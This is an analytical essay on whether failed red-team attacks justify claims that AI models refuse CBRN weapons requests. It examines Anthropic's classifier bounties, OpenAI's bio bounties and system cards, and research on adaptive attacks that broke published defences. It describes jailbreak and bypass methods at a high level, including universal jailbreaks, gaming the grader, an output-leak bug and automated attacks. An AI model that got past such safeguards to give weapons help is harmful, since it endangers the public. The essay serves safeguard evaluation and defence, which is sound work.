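# Red-team resistance as evidence that an AI model refuses CBRN requests

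## What a refusal claim says and how it is tested

Developers of advanced AI models build them to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A refusal claim states that a deployed system refuses such requests, with some stated or implied reliability. The usual evidence comes from red teams, which are people or programs that try to get the forbidden help on behalf of the developer or an outside evaluator. If no attempt succeeds, the test has a clean result, which the developer cites in support of the claim. The strength of that support is harder to judge than it looks, partly because "the model refuses" can stand for several claims of very different strength.

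### Why refusal came to matter

Developers could once make the easier argument that a model knew too little to help anyone build a weapon, so it hardly mattered whether it refused. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) calls this an "inability safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. According to the paper, once tests show that the model without its protections can give meaningful help, the developer has to argue instead from safeguards, meaning whatever stops a capable model from giving that help.

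The change came with two releases in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them. Under its own policy, Anthropic must apply such protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. A model crosses the threshold for CBRN weapons when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying them. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be safely below that threshold. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, so it applied the protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model had done so.

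OpenAI took the same step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that browses the web and runs code for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product the company had classed as "High" in biological risk. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, gives reasoning much like Anthropic's. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", which is its definition of High, but chose to act as though it could. Other companies did the same in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

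OpenAI has since applied the High label routinely. It gave the label to the thinking version of GPT-5 on the same precautionary grounds, and later to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in the Instant line to carry it. Its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is also rated High. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores above OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, although two of those tests may have become too easy to tell models apart. The model scored below the threshold on all four of the newer tests for Critical, the next level. A model would reach Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with no human involved.

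Refusal training also makes capability harder to measure. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, but it had declined to answer many of them. To get a cautious upper estimate, OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the expert baseline of 80%.

### The layers a request passes through

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests advanced models. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards limit what a person with access can get out of the system. Access safeguards keep some people from using the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn.

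In ChatGPT Agent, refusal training is the innermost layer of protection. OpenAI trained the model to decline any request for help with weaponisation and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Two classifiers, which are separate models, check inputs and outputs and block what they classify as harmful. A fast one flags anything to do with biology, then a slower reasoning model assigns the content to a category in a threat taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. Both run on user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also monitor accounts for users who repeatedly seek harmful help, ban them and in extreme cases may notify the police. Anthropic uses much the same safeguards for Opus 4. Astra also has classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity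 while it writes and can pause an answer midway. OpenAI first deployed these with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A test may cover one of these layers or several, and a headline number can obscure which. OpenAI tested the ChatGPT Agent model, without its classifiers, on prompts from red teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates, and 87.9% of its responses were safe. On a separate, deliberately hard set of examples, the slower classifier caught 83.8% of what it should have. Multiplying the two miss rates gives about 2%, but that would be the share of attacks that get through both layers only if prompts that fool the model were no more likely than others to fool the classifier, and attackers look for prompts that fool both. OpenAI writes that it trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them, which is a sensible aim but doesn't establish how correlated they are.

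Account bans need to be tested separately. Clymer and colleagues observe that if a developer kept banning its red team, the testers would spend less time looking for vulnerabilities and the results would vary more. They propose leaving the testers' accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding time to their score for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. OpenAI ran a smaller test for ChatGPT Agent, sending two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process. Its reviewers banned every tester who had been active. This is somewhat reassuring, but testers have less reason than criminals to avoid detection.

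A test can also cover a narrower subject than the claim it supports. OpenAI's High category covers biological and chemical weapons, but the company prioritizes biological evaluations within it. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons at launch. A claim about "CBRN requests" may therefore rest mostly on evidence about biological weapons.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed set of harmful prompts. The developer runs them all, a judge (usually another model) scores the answers, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produced harmful help. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 machine-written attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% against one with classifiers. Such a set is easy to rerun and good for comparing systems, but it becomes less informative over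 time because a developer can train against it, knowingly or not. For Astra, OpenAI addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker program it had not used to produce the training data.

Human red-teaming is usually adaptive because a person, unlike a fixed prompt, can react to a refusal. The tester designs an attack for a particular defence, looks at the response and revises the attack. Some testers work by invitation. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave 16 people with biosafety-relevant doctorates a pre-release version of the product and asked them to score as highly as they could on a rubric drawn from its threat model. Others work for a bounty, paid only if they succeed. In its classifier study, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single reusable method that gets a system to answer most or all requests in a harmful category (here, all ten questions on a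 list). The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, without success. Testers sometimes get help that no outside attacker would have. The UK institute, for instance, could read the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and the text of its policies.

Automated attackers, which fall between the other two kinds, are models that probe the target, read its replies and change their approach over many turns, at a scale no human team could match. OpenAI reports these results by attacker budget, and a model passes a budget of *n* attempts only if all *n* fail. Under this strict measure, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of complying on each independent attempt would pass a budget of one attempt 99.9% of the time, but a budget of 1,000 attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra, covering both cyber and biological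 safeguards, took about 200,000 hours of computation on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, counting only the target model's computation.

Any of these tests can run against the bare model or against the model with its safeguards, and OpenAI's work on Astra includes both.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Kind | What the attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| Static jailbreak evaluation | Fixed set | Model alone |
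| Biology refusal evaluation | Fixed set | Model alone |
| Multi-turn jailbreak evaluation | Automated attackers | Model alone |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | Fixed set | Model with safeguards |
| Search for new universal jailbreaks | Automated attackers | Model with safeguards |
| Four private red-teaming firms | People with automated tools | Model with safeguards, plus feedback on which stage blocked them |

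In OpenAI's own biology evaluation, the model alone scored 0.998 for safety on the most severe requests. In BioTIER, which the biosecurity group SecureBio runs, the version with safeguards refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. These results could both be correct, because the evaluations use different requests and scoring methods, and the two organisations may well disagree about which requests a model should refuse. But neither number is Astra's overall refusal rate, and readers can learn very little from a refusal rate without the list of requests used to measure it.

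### A ladder of claims

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 harmful biology prompts, runs them against its system and gets no harmful answer. The developer can then make any of six claims, each of which requires a further assumption.

1. *No failure in N prompts.* This only records what happened. It needs a judge that scored the 1,000 answers correctly, and nothing else.
2. *The failure rate is below x on this kind of prompt.* Now the developer is talking about the 1,001st prompt. It must add that the 1,000 were a fair sample of some definable kind, and that they did not all test the same thing in different words.
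3. *No universal jailbreak found with effort E.* A method that unlocks every request could exist without a single one of the 1,000 prompts having used it, because drawing a sample is not the same as searching. So the developer hires 20 testers for 50 hours each, and they find nothing. The new premise is that they really did search for a reusable method, and that the rules of the test would have recognised one.
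4. *A bypass costs at least C.* The 1,000 hours describe what these 20 people failed to do. To turn them into a price that an attacker must pay, the developer has to assume that the testers were at least as skilled, equipped and motivated as the attacker, and that they were not simply unlucky.
5. *The model reliably refuses.* Suppose a bypass really does cost 1,000 hours. One person who pays that price can post the method online, and the next person pays nothing. The developer must add that this will seldom happen or will not matter for long, that the system on sale is the one the team tested, and that ordinary requests do not leak harmful answers one at a time.
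6. *The remaining risk is acceptable.* This depends on how many people would try, how much harm a rare failure would do and how far those people would get without the model. It also depends on how much risk is tolerable, which no amount of red-teaming can settle.

The claims are ordered by how far each reaches beyond the test, but they are not strictly nested. For example, a system can leak single answers and still have no universal jailbreak. Anthropic states that its ASL-3 measures are not meant to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. OpenAI is also less worried about one bad response getting past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Both companies could in principle defend the claim about acceptable risk while admitting that refusals sometimes fail.

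Developers' published claims vary in strength. The outcome of Anthropic's bounty is a claim about effort. For Astra, OpenAI concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and says it wants finding one to take considerable time and effort, but doesn't specify how much. Anthropic's judgment that its ASL-3 measures make the system "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it is close to a claim of reliable refusal. The ChatGPT Agent card goes further and claims that "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". Yet in the same document OpenAI accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release, and calls the risk "sufficiently minimized" because discovery would be hard, bans would deter people and the company would patch quickly. Most of that argument rests on premises that a clean red-team result doesn't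 establish.

People who work on these tests disagree about how strong a claim a clean result can support. Developers' own documents come closest to the view that a system can be said to refuse if it has withstood a long, skilled and well-paid attack. Sceptics answer that the attack may have failed because of the attackers' limits as much as the system's safeguards, so a safe model and an unsafe one could easily produce the same clean result. Clymer and colleagues take a third view, that evaluators should measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards instead of asking whether they held, and then work out how many would-be attackers would spend that much time.

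## The case that surviving attack justifies the claim

A company may offer thousands of dollars to people who are good at breaking AI models, tell them how the defences work and give them two months. Developers argue that if there were an easy way in, somebody would probably find it and collect the money, so when nobody does, the natural explanation is that none exists.

In the 2025 bounty on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people made a serious attempt to find a universal jailbreak, and all of them failed. If each had an independent one-in-20 chance of finding one, all 183 would fail in only about one in 12,000 such contests. If the chance was one in 100, they would all fail about 16% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that a typical participant couldn't break the system, but much weaker evidence about people with rarer skills. Assuming independence also makes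 the evidence look stronger than it is, because people who have learned the same tricks tend to fail at the same things.

### The 2025 bounty

Anthropic's classifier tests are probably the best documented example of this argument. Its "Constitutional Classifiers" are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that sort content into permitted and restricted categories. For the prototype, Anthropic had a helpful-only model (one without refusal training) write queries and answers in both categories. Anthropic then added translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checks what the user types. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, repeatedly estimating how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if that estimate gets too high.

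Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, nearly all of them selected after a Claude model scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. They included professors, contractors with experience of red-teaming language models, and newcomers. Anthropic counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. It estimated their hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, about 26 per active tester, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" therefore reflects the low end of that range, although Anthropic warns that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

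For each of the ten CBRN questions, Anthropic collected answers from the helpful-only model, listed their key points and had a language model mark each submission against that list. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from the unprotected model. Payment rose with the number of questions answered.

No tester succeeded on all ten questions. Anthropic received 113 reports and set aside 28 of them as inapplicable, off-topic or superseded. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an answer from an unprotected model, no report succeeded on more than five, and no tester succeeded on more than six even with all of their reports combined. Some harmful information did get out, and Anthropic paid participants $95,000 over the programme. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with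 over 30 reports succeeding on the easiest and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten might have produced a different overall result.

One report at first appeared to clear all ten. Anthropic traced this to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is a fair judgment of the classifiers, but the refusal claim covers the whole deployed system, including its bugs, and an attacker would still have received the text.

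Anthropic also discounts many of the partial successes. It found that testers with the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that touched many points on the checklist. Its staff read a number of these answers and judged that the scores overstated their usefulness for doing harm. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. These findings help the developers' case because they mean the reported leaks exaggerate what a would-be weapon-maker could have used, but they depend on the company's own reading of attacks on its own product.

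Anthropic replayed a random tenth of the bounty queries against several versions of the system to measure how much each layer contributed. The helpful-only model gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, a low figure that Anthropic attributes to testers having changed the meaning of the questions. Refusal training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The model's trained refusals therefore contributed very little on these prompts, and a claim that "the model refuses" would have credited them with protection that came mostly from the classifiers.

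### Why the testers may have had it easy

The test was in some respects easier than a real attack, which strengthens the argument. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A novice trying to build a weapon gets no such feedback. He can check an answer only by acting on it or by already having the expertise he wanted from the model.

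Developers also respond to the harmful information that did leak by pointing out that a complicated process has many steps, and someone who can't check the model's work needs reliable answers to nearly all of them. Anthropic illustrates this with a simplified process of *N* sequential steps. It assumes the attacker does as well as the best tester, getting a detailed answer at each step with probability 0.6 and a partial one otherwise. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is then 0.6 to the power *N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

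Anthropic calls this an illustration and admits that the steps may be neither independent nor equally hard. If a method that works on one step usually works on the next, or if an attacker can retry a failed step with a different method, the chance of completing the process falls far more slowly than 0.6 to the power *N*. Universal jailbreaks are worrying because they make success on different steps correlated, so a calculation that assumes independence applies only in their absence.

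Other features of the test, several of which Anthropic itself lists, made it easier for the classifiers to pass. The participants were only a subset of possible adversaries. They earned their money once an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a better one. The questions were fixed in advance and asked in an ordinary chat, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would do with other questions or in other settings.

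### From the prototype to a public test

A more basic problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A system that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, so some of the prototype's resistance may have come from refusing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that it put robustness first and that the refusal rate was impractical, so the clean result applies to a version that was not going to be sold.

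Anthropic then built a version that people could use. It trained smaller classifiers with a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons, expanded the list of permitted content and chose thresholds that kept false alarms under fixed limits. This version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the broader CBRN constitution, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, far less than the prototype did.

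The evidence for this version came mainly from automated tests, in which attack success fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic had first removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers even from a helpful-only model, which helps explain why the starting figure was so much higher than the 14% in the replayed bounty queries. It also held back for testing 5,681 attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data, some of them designed to beat classifiers. No single technique got answers to all ten questions. Testing on unfamiliar techniques is a good way to check that a classifier hasn't merely memorised its training examples. But the prompts couldn't adapt to the classifiers' responses as a human attacker can.

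From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. In all, 13,960 people tried, spending more than 10,000 hours.

No participant cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another's method borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and rework the method for some questions. The other two got every question answered without a method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

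It gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier to beat than a real deployment. Participants had an automated grader that told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, and a real attacker would not. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have spotted people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses. Both points are reasonable. But the grader also made errors that worked against participants, refusing to mark about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of all submissions.

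The lower refusal rate may well have contributed to the attackers' success, but Anthropic's account includes no refusal rate for the demonstration, and much else had changed. The subject had narrowed from CBRN to chemical weapons, there were eight questions instead of ten, anyone could take part, and testers had constant feedback instead of a single retry. The two results do show that "over 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" could not safely be carried over from one version of the method to another, since a similar amount of effort a few weeks later produced a universal jailbreak.

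### The 2026 successor

In January 2026 Anthropic published results for a new generation of its classifiers, Constitutional Classifiers++. Further testing had found two classes of attack that the old design handled badly because its classifiers examined the question and the answer separately. Anthropic first addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. This took 50% more compute to run, so Anthropic put a less demanding classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, that first classifier is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, which have to be computed anyway.

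Anthropic ran bounties against all four designs, with a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Because some designs faced far more attacks than others, its main measure is the discovery rate, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected answer.

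| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Discovery rate per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

These results support the developers' argument better than the 2025 bounty did. They partly answer the sceptics' suspicion that the testers weren't good enough, because much the same procedure had found 13 serious weaknesses in an older system, four of them universal. The new system was also practical. It flagged only 0.05% of queries during a month-long trial on real traffic, so it can't be accused of passing by refusing half of what people asked, as the prototype could. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system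 adds about 1% to the computation required.

The table's comparison of the four systems is weaker than it looks. Anthropic changed the test along the way, replacing four of the eight questions, raising some rewards and giving participants sample questions with the marking scheme. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Anthropic thinks this matters little because most of the robustness comes from the classifiers. The production version's rate is based on a single discovery. If that version had the same rate of vulnerabilities per query as the previous generation, and discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in a campaign of that size. The improvement is likely real, but its size can't be determined from one discovery.

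Anthropic also measured how long people took to find an attack, using the times they reported. The four universal jailbreaks against the last generation took 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took a mean of 33 hours. The only one in the production version took 30, the longest time to a first vulnerability for any system. These times count one person's hours, whereas the whole campaign on the production version took an estimated 1,736. A long minimum is encouraging because it means that nobody found a quick attack. But the minimum tends to be longer when fewer people are looking, and the production version received the least testing of the four. Anthropic acknowledges that its other measures depend much more on the volume of testing than the discovery rate does.

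A footnote contains the most awkward fact for the developers' position. The bounty on the two-stage cascade ended after 569,000 queries without a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with what Anthropic describes as substantial effort and automated tools. So in at least one case, extensive testing found no universal jailbreak even though such jailbreaks existed. The paper reports no comparable expert success against the production version. It thanks government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system, but doesn't give their results.

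A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model's answers noticeably worse, which would reduce the harm from any given bypass. Anthropic tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and measured how well the model then answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. But Anthropic infers from the gap between the two scores that attackers can probably find new jailbreaks that reduce accuracy even less.

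### OpenAI's bounty

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biology since 2025, but their results are much harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications that April, kept the top prize but cut the list to five questions. The program covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, one of the applications that offer the model, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

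In July OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July. The company may also pay smaller sums for partial successes.

The July announcement leaves out how many people took part in the earlier rounds, how long they spent and whether anyone won. Participants can't supply these details because they sign non-disclosure agreements, which in the GPT-5.5 round covered every prompt, answer and finding. The larger reward doesn't show whether anyone succeeded, since a company might raise it in either case. OpenAI has good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of hours people spent looking for one. So far, the bounty is evidence that OpenAI looks for universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't give outsiders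 evidence that people searched and found none.

Even a published result in which no one won the prize would need careful interpretation. Winning is hard because it takes a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a fresh chat. A real attacker could use a different prompt for each question, or spend a long conversation on one of them. Cutting the list from ten questions to five makes the prize easier to win, so a failure to win it would be somewhat more informative than in the first round.

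### What the 2026 system cards claim

By the summer of 2026, developers were relying on safeguards of this kind to release much more capable models. In June, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributed the timing of Fable 5's release to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

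Fable 5 has two sets of classifiers for biology and chemistry, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). The first blocks harmful requests and has been standard on Anthropic's recent frontier models. The second is new and responds to a much broader range of content on these subjects. When it is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic writes that it prioritized robustness and coverage over precision so it could launch sooner. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback of any kind.

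A broad filter is easier to defend than a narrow one because an attacker has to disguise the whole subject of a conversation, not just its harmful part. In the 2025 prototype, that breadth led to refusals for nearly half of all traffic, which made it impractical. When Fable 5's filter is triggered, users usually get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and they will tolerate that more readily.

The card's claims about chemical and biological weapons concern risk and are fairly modest. One of the two threats it distinguishes is that the model helps people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as capable of this and lists the protections it applies in response: real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempted from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, a rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. With these in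 place, it judges the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible".

The other threat is that the model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 falls short of that, though much less clearly than earlier models did, and calls the resulting risk low "but higher than for any previous model". It adds that a sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Jailbreak testing doesn't measure the risk of theft, because a thief doesn't have to get past the classifiers.

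SecurityWeek reports extensive internal red-teaming of the safeguard classifiers, followed by an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours that produced no universal jailbreak. It is unclear how many of those hours, if any, were spent on biology. This matters because the card's most confident statement, that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", refers only to cybersecurity. A reader who saw the 1,000 hours alongside that statement could easily mistake evidence about the cyber classifiers for evidence about the biology ones.

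OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in more varied ways, but its stated aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and laborious to find is no more ambitious than Anthropic's conclusion.

### What the position concedes

Developers who cite surviving attack as evidence usually claim to have made misuse harder, and seldom impossible. At the end of its 2025 classifier paper, Anthropic predicts that continued testing will probably expose vulnerabilities and recommends that developers add monitoring and rapid patching. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says the classifiers may not stop every universal jailbreak, but argues that those that get through take far more effort to discover. A year later, with better classifiers, it still wrote that "no AI systems currently on the market have perfectly robust defenses". According to VKTR, the company acknowledged at the launch of Fable 5 that preventing universal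 jailbreaks completely is likely impossible. One of its risk reports has a section on the threat from highly effective universal jailbreaks that are already public, including how available they are and how they get fixed.

These concessions make the position easier to defend, because a single jailbreak refutes the claim that a system can't be broken but not the claim that it is hard to break. In the February 2025 demonstration, a participant found a universal jailbreak after the system had resisted for five days. Anthropic could honestly report this result as evidence that its classifiers help to reduce the risk.

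However, a claim that a system is hard to break is very difficult to refute if it doesn't specify how hard. If 3,000 hours without a jailbreak and 3,700 hours with one both count as evidence for the claim, it isn't obvious what result would have counted against it. Anthropic has supplied some of the numbers that would make the claim testable. For example, the one high-risk attack on its production classifiers took 30 hours to find. Whether that is hard enough depends on who is likely to try and what they would gain, neither of which can be learned from a test that finds no jailbreak.

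## The case that a clean result proves little

Even the modest claim that a system is hard to break is based on failed attacks, and sceptics doubt that outsiders can learn much from them.

### One example against every possible input

One working jailbreak proves that someone can break a system, but to prove that nobody can, a tester would have to rule out every possible input, and there are far too many to try. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could receive about 10 to the power 94 different 20-token messages, while the largest bounty campaign in Anthropic's 2026 results ran to 695,000 queries.

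Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness "a negative goal" because a defence succeeds only if no attack gets past it. They also show that random testing helps little. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately and needs to find only one.

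A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input without trying each one. But the proofs that Carlini and colleagues describe usually cover only a specific set of examples. For instance, a proof might guarantee that no small change to certain images will fool a classifier, but that guarantee would not extend to other images. Bengio and colleagues add that such proofs assume the system will be used under the conditions of the test, and that nobody can yet scale them to large models. A proof about refusals would also need an exact definition of a harmful answer, which is probably harder to write than a limit on how far an image may change.

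Developers can accept all of this, because it applies to any general claim that rests on limited observation, such as a drug trial's conclusion about future patients. The strength of a clean result depends on how likely the red team was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a weakness within reach of a skilled attacker. If the red team had a 90% chance of finding such a weakness, a clean result lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 9%. If the team had only a 20% chance, the estimate falls only to about 44%. In both cases the developer would report that testers found no jailbreak.

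Carlini and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that if a powerful adversary tries and fails to make a system misbehave, that is "strong evidence" that random events won't make it misbehave either. They are more guarded about deliberate attacks. They think people can believe in a defence only after serious attempts to defeat it have failed, and they warn that attacks very often fail because the tester has made a correctable mistake. So the dispute is about whether a given red team's chance of finding a weakness that exists is closer to nine in ten or two in ten, and sceptics think testers have a long history of overestimating that chance.

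### Defences that passed their tests

Much of that history concerns image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. They call the altered pictures adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, was supposed to be a general-purpose way of making neural networks more robust. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes what followed. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Then, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on what the three researchers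 called obfuscated gradients, and they defeated all seven at least partly.

An attack program can use a gradient to find small changes to an input that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. If a defence scrambles the gradient, the program fails, but the mistakes are still there and can be found in other ways. Those seven defences did well in their original tests partly because they interfered with the tests.

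Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidance in response to failures like these. They ask researchers who have built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it, assuming the attacker knows how it works. They also recommend checks on the attack itself. For example, it should succeed against a similar model that has no defence, and doubling the length of its search shouldn't turn up more failures. Even so, they warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item on their checklist.

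Testing improved, but many defences still failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no authors tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. In most cases, the defended classifier ended up no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one.

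They needed no new techniques for this. The original teams had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. But they published the outcome for every defence they selected, and every original team that replied agreed that the attacks worked. These failures are more troubling than the earlier ones because most of the original teams had tried adaptive attacks and still reached the wrong conclusion.

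Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing of language model defences had become worse than testing of image classifiers was ten years earlier, because researchers mostly reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran generic attack programs with small budgets. Their team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with automated methods and also ran a competition for more than 500 people. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve. One defence went from 2% on a standard set of attacks to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters tested still let through 71%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so lenient automated grading doesn't explain the high figures.

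It is less clear how far these numbers apply to CBRN refusals. Most of the twelve defences were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for someone else. The two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, though, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%. None of the twelve was the full combination of classifiers, monitoring and account bans that Anthropic or OpenAI uses. The attackers also had advantages that ordinary users lack. In some tests, for example, they could see a filter's confidence score.

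Commercial safeguards have since failed in a similar way. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that evaded Anthropic's classifiers. Human testers had found only one universal jailbreak against those classifiers in more than 3,700 hours.

A defence that was eventually broken may still have been worth having. The UK AI Security Institute needed months of research to develop its attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled people with less time. Xander Davies of the institute noted in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every frontier model could still be broken,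 but that some had come to take much longer to break.

The academic papers are also consistent with this reply. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. They still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Tramèr and colleagues say they don't regard the techniques they defeated as worthless. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training, a defence for image classifiers that trains the model on attacks against itself, has held up in practice. But it scales poorly to large models, makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs and doesn't protect against kinds of attack that the training left out.

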